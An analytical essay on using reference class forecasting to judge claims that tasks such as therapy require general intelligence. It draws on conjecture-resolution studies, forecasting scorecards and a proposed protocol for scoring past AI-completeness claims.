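Flyvbjerg describes a three-step forecasting method in which the planner picks a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project within that distribution. The class has to be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful but narrow enough that its members are comparable with the new project.

He illustrates this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about his team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

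The expert's answer was useful because he included the teams that gave up. But he was working from memory, and teams that disbanded are easier to forget than teams that published their books, so the true share that gave up may have been higher than 40 per cent. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and argued that the method gives a rough idea of the answer if the class is properly chosen.

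*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People who call a task AI-complete often do this when they reason only about the task. Their critics look at past claims but skip Flyvbjerg's second step, which is to establish the distribution of outcomes, because they list only the failures.

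### Candidate classes

In 2022 Latent Space listed doing a therapist's work at or above human level as an AGI-hard task. Any of the classes below could supply a base rate for that claim. The counts are rough and come from claims already discussed.

| Class | Scorable claims | Refuted, if language models are general | Refuted, if they are narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks named in early explanations of "AI-complete" | 7 | 2 (29%) | 4 (57%) |
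| Dated statements by researchers that a task needs general intelligence | 6 | 2 (33%) | 4 (67%) |
| Claims that machines will never do something | No list | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claims about open-ended work | 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) |

The broadest class would contain everything that anyone has called AI-complete. The tasks in early explanations of the term are a small sample of it. A search for the phrase would find most of its members. But a blogger's list would count as much as a researcher's argument, and the class would mix whole fields, such as vision, with single skills.

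The six statements by researchers are Hofstadter's about chess, Shapiro's about natural language, vision and robotics, Yampolskiy's about programming, and Levesque and colleagues' about Winograd schemas. Narrow programs have refuted those about chess and Winograd schemas. Language models may have met the standard for natural language, and perhaps for programming. This class fits the question best because these researchers had thought about a task and said what they believed it required. But six well-known statements are a poor sample of what researchers have written since 1979.

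People often cite claims that machines will never do something, such as Bar-Hillel's view that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen". Any machine that does the task refutes such a claim, even one with general intelligence, so these claims should fail more often than AI-completeness claims about the same tasks. The therapist claim is not one of these, since Latent Space's writers assume that AGI could do the job. Some claims of this kind are certainly true. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that McCarthy's candidate, validity in first-order logic, is undecidable.

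Someone who thinks therapy has little in common with chess might prefer to compare it with other open-ended tasks, which have no fixed rules and present situations nobody can fully list beforehand. The earlier table has four of these: seeing as well as a human, using language as well as a human, driving anywhere, and dealing with unexpected circumstances. No machine that everyone considers narrow has done any of them, but four claims are weak evidence. Even if each such claim had a 53 per cent chance of being refuted by now, four independent ones would all remain unrefuted about one time in twenty.

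Circular sorting is a bigger risk for this class. If people call a task open-ended only while machines fail at it, the class will never contain a refuted claim. Object recognition, for example, seemed open-ended until researchers reduced it to classifying photographs. A fairer rule would judge each task by its description when the claim was made, based on whether that description fixed every permitted move and let a program check the result.

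### Forecasts that automation was near

A fair reference class should also include predictions that underestimated how hard a problem was. In 2015 Elon Musk predicted a fully autonomous Tesla by 2018 and regulatory approval by 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that he missed both dates in the scorecard kept by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Several large carmakers also promised Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within a limited area or set of conditions, by 2021. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) counts that forecast as a failure, although Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix was already running.

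In arguments about AI progress, each side tends to cite the cases that support its view. Optimists mention chess, Go and programming contests, where sceptics have lost bets. Sceptics mention driving and factory work, and companies such as Cruise, a robotaxi firm that General Motors stopped funding in 2024. Both sides can have their facts right, because games and contests are far easier for machines than driving and factory work.

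Missed dates are weak evidence about what a task requires. Musk's forecast would have failed whether driving needs general intelligence or only another ten years of engineering. Missed dates are better evidence about how much to trust the forecasters.

Brooks's scorecard is a better model than either side's examples because it keeps the undecided cases. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions covering the years up to 2050 because he saw so much hype about driving, AI and space travel (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He has now scored every prediction dated before 2030 and has 19 left, five of which he marked "not in my lifetime". But he chose subjects on which he thought others were too optimistic, so his score is not a base rate for forecasts of automation in general.

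### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has something closer to a proper denominator. A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. Conjectures usually have an author and a date, mathematicians agree on what would settle them, and famous ones stay on lists while they are open. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* names notable conjectures as one of the classes people use to estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

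In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland, writing in New Scientist, used 18 solved problems to estimate that the P versus NP problem had roughly a 50 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. One reader objected that the estimate looked only at problems that mathematicians had solved. The tally of supposedly AI-complete tasks that have since been solved has the same flaw.

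Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to correct this by starting from a Wikipedia list of about 160 conjectures. They could date 144 of them, of which mathematicians had settled 60 and left 84 open. The simplest model that fitted gave every conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being settled each year, so the share still open after t years is:

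S(t) = exp(−0.01t)

On average, a conjecture would go unproved for 100 years. Hisano and Sornette also tried three more complicated models, but they had too little data to tell which was best.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024 at 41 per cent. Their formula gives that figure for the full 53 years after Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971, since 1 − exp(−0.53) is 0.41. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and for the remaining 12 the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11 per cent. They write that they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, which would raise the figure, but the formula gives 41 per cent without that allowance. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

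Bergal did a similar study for AI Impacts, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and drew a Kaplan–Meier curve, which closely fitted a half-life of 117 years, the time after which half the conjectures would be settled. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies a half-life of 69 years. After 50 years, 74 per cent of conjectures would still be open by Bergal's estimate, and 61 per cent by theirs. The estimates differ by 13 points even though the two studies used much the same source, on a subject where dates and standards are unusually clear.

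Both lists depend on what people remember. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make conjectures seem to be solved faster than they are. Hisano and Sornette think that many conjectures settled within a few years or decades are missing because only those that stay open for a long time become famous. This would make conjectures seem to be solved more slowly than they are.

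Past solving rates may also not last. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". By August, another Quanta article reported that many mathematicians saw a "phase transition" in what the models could do. OpenAI had just announced ten more advances by one model, including solutions to three of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. Neither curve can reflect this change, since one study ended in 2012 and the other in 2020.

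Mathematicians can settle a conjecture by proving it or finding a counterexample, whereas a true AI-completeness claim cannot be confirmed until general machines exist. A study of such claims could still copy the method used to study conjectures, which was to start from a list compiled for another purpose, date every entry and keep the open ones.

### A protocol

Nobody has done this for AI-completeness claims. A study could proceed as follows.

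1. Choose the sources and dates before reading any claims. One option is every paper in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, that appeared before 2016 and contains "AI-complete" or "AI-hard". Every claim would then have had at least ten years to fall.
2. Decide what wording qualifies. "Requires general intelligence" would count, but "hard" or "a sign of real AI" would not. Record any hedging, and whether the writer made the claim or only reported it. Also record statements that a task does not need general intelligence, so that readers can see how many experts disagreed.
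3. Have two people separately write down what a machine would have to do to refute each claim, in terms as close to the original as possible. If their standards differ in ways they can't reconcile, mark the claim as unscorable.
4. Write a test for generality that applies to every machine, such as a list of unrelated tasks it must be able to learn. Do this before anyone scores the claims.
5. Ask two other people to find out whether a machine has met each standard, when it first did so, and whether that machine was general.
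6. Keep the open and unscorable claims in the list, and publish their numbers.
7. Group claims that a single advance would probably settle together, whether or not they have fallen.
8. Report the lower bound on the share of false claims, an upper bound if any claims have been confirmed, and a survival curve.

Step 3 is the easiest to do badly, because two people can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

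κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters sort 40 claims into scorable and unscorable, each calls 70 per cent of them scorable, and they agree on 32. Then p_o is 0.80 and p_e is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, so κ is 0.52, which is only moderate agreement. Researchers would need to publish the results with and without the eight disputed claims. Raters will also know that machines have won at chess, and may set a standard that fits that result, so different people should check the outcomes.

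Grouping also needs to be consistent. If a study counted three language tasks solved by the same method as one failure, but counted three open physical tasks separately, the refuted share would be too low. Step 7 avoids this by grouping both kinds. The groups would mainly affect how much uncertainty the study reports.

About 80 independent claims would be enough to estimate a refuted share near 30 per cent to within 10 points either way. If the claims were as closely related as in the earlier example, where 20 tasks gave only as much information as about 6 independent ones, the study would need about 275. The phrase search would miss anyone who never used the term, including Hofstadter, so a second source, such as all the AI textbooks in one large library, would be worth adding.

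### Four ways to score the same claims

Until someone does this work, the earlier table of tasks is the closest thing to a data set. It falls short of step 1 because it contains claims people remembered rather than a sample, but it can show how much the scoring rules matter. Of the ten claims assessed earlier, five count as settled, including two that depend on language models, and one is too vague to score.

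| Rule | Claims counted | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled claims only | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| All precise claims | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Vague claim included | 10 | 5 or 6 | 50% or 60% |
| All precise claims, language models counted as general | 9 | 3 | 33% |

Language models count as narrow in the first three rows, and the vague claim counts as either open or refuted in the third. The share ranges from 33 to 100 per cent, even though what machines have done is the same throughout. Counting language models as general would lower the settled-only share to 60 per cent, since two claims would be confirmed.

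A stricter rule about wording does not necessarily lower the share of claims that have been refuted. Six of the nine precise claims state or report that general intelligence is needed, while the other three only come close to saying so. Narrow machines have refuted three of the six (50 per cent), or four (67 per cent) if language models count as narrow. Only the two Jargon File entries are precise, first-hand and free of hedging. One of them is refuted if language models count as narrow, and neither is if they count as general.

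A survival curve also uses the claims' ages. If language models count as general, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the nine precise claims is 58 per cent survival at 22 years, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. The two conjecture studies imply that 80 to 88 per cent of conjectures would still be open at that age. AI-completeness claims may therefore fail faster than conjectures are settled, but the gap is less than two standard errors.

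If language models count as narrow, the estimate drops to 44 per cent when they learn to use language, and to zero when they reach Bar-Hillel's standard for translation. The drop to zero comes from his claim alone, because no other claim on the list is old enough to have been observed that long. A careful study would stop the curve once only a few claims were left.

No scoring rule can correct for how the list was compiled. If people were twice as likely to remember a claim that had fallen as one that was still open, the corrected figure for precise claims would be 38 per cent, not 56. That difference is almost as large as the one between counting language models as narrow and as general.

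### Whether people will choose the class that suits them

Critics call this kind of reasoning "reference class tennis" because each side can answer the other's reference class with one that better suits its own view. A doubter would compare the therapist claim with everything ever called AI-complete, and a believer with open-ended work.

Forecasters also have to choose a reference class. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used classes of past technological developments to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. His central estimate was 8 per cent, but other plausible choices gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

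Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, wants people to stop using the term "outside view", the usual name for reasoning from similar cases. He thinks that only about a fifth of those who use it have a reference class in mind. The others may be extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or reacting to an idea that sounds strange, yet the term gives their reasoning the credibility of a method that has done well in forecasting experiments. He still favours real reference classes, and agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that they need a larger sample and a closer match than an analogy does. A reviewer of the post replied that misuse is no reason to drop a term, since people also misuse words such as "truth".

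Under Yudkowsky's test, a new case belongs in a reference class unless it differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. The early AI-complete tasks include daydreaming, robotics and word senses, which are so different that almost any task would pass. Flyvbjerg also asks for a narrow class, because one that varied would provide little evidence about therapy.

The objection is a good one against anyone who picks a class after seeing the outcomes. It is weaker if the sources and wording are fixed beforehand, and weaker still if a doubter and a believer write the rules together, much as Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks for their bet. They could publish the rates for several classes instead of agreeing on one, and the choice of class would hardly matter if all the rates were well above or well below half. It matters at present because the rates in the table of candidate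 classes run from 0 to 67 per cent.

### Whether a specific argument should outweigh the base rate

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman advised starting from the base rate and then adjusting it. For example, someone guessing a woman's height should start from the average for women in her city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Likewise, a claimant with a good argument about one task should start from the history of other tasks and adjust for the argument, rather than treat that history as irrelevant.

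The base rate gives the starting odds that a claim is false, and evidence against the claim multiplies those odds. Suppose a third of AI-completeness claims are false, so the odds that a new one is false are 1 to 2. A critic then finds that the claimant has assumed that machines must do the task the way people do. If false claims contain this mistake twice as often as true ones, the odds become even, which is a 50 per cent chance that the claim is false. If the base rate is 56 per cent instead of a third, the same discovery raises that chance to 71 per cent.

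The claimant can use the same arithmetic. If one past claim in three was false, a claimant who wants to be 95 per cent sure that a new claim is true needs an argument about 9.5 times as common among true claims as among false ones. If 56 per cent were false, the argument would have to be about 24 times as common. Past claimants also had arguments. Hofstadter thought about what playing chess involves, and Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box still sounds convincing. The base rate already includes claims with arguments as good as theirs, so a new argument has to be better.

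The results of detailed arguments also depend on choices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of AGI that could do nearly all valuable work at human-level cost by 2043. They listed ten necessary steps, gave each a probability between 16 and 95 per cent, and multiplied them to get 0.4 per cent. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that each of theirs assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Ten steps at about 58 per cent each would give the same result. At 79 per cent each, the result would be 10 per cent, the lowest estimate among the judges of the contest they had entered.

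A few arguments are strong enough to override any base rate. Church and Turing proved that no program can decide validity in first-order logic, so we can accept that claim without asking how often similar claims have failed. The nearest equivalent for an AI-completeness claim is a reduction like Yampolskiy's, which turns any problem people can solve into a question in a Turing Test. A similar reduction could be attempted for therapy, since a client may bring up any subject, but it would not show that therapy needs general intelligence, because therapists can do their job well without being able to answer every question a client might ask.
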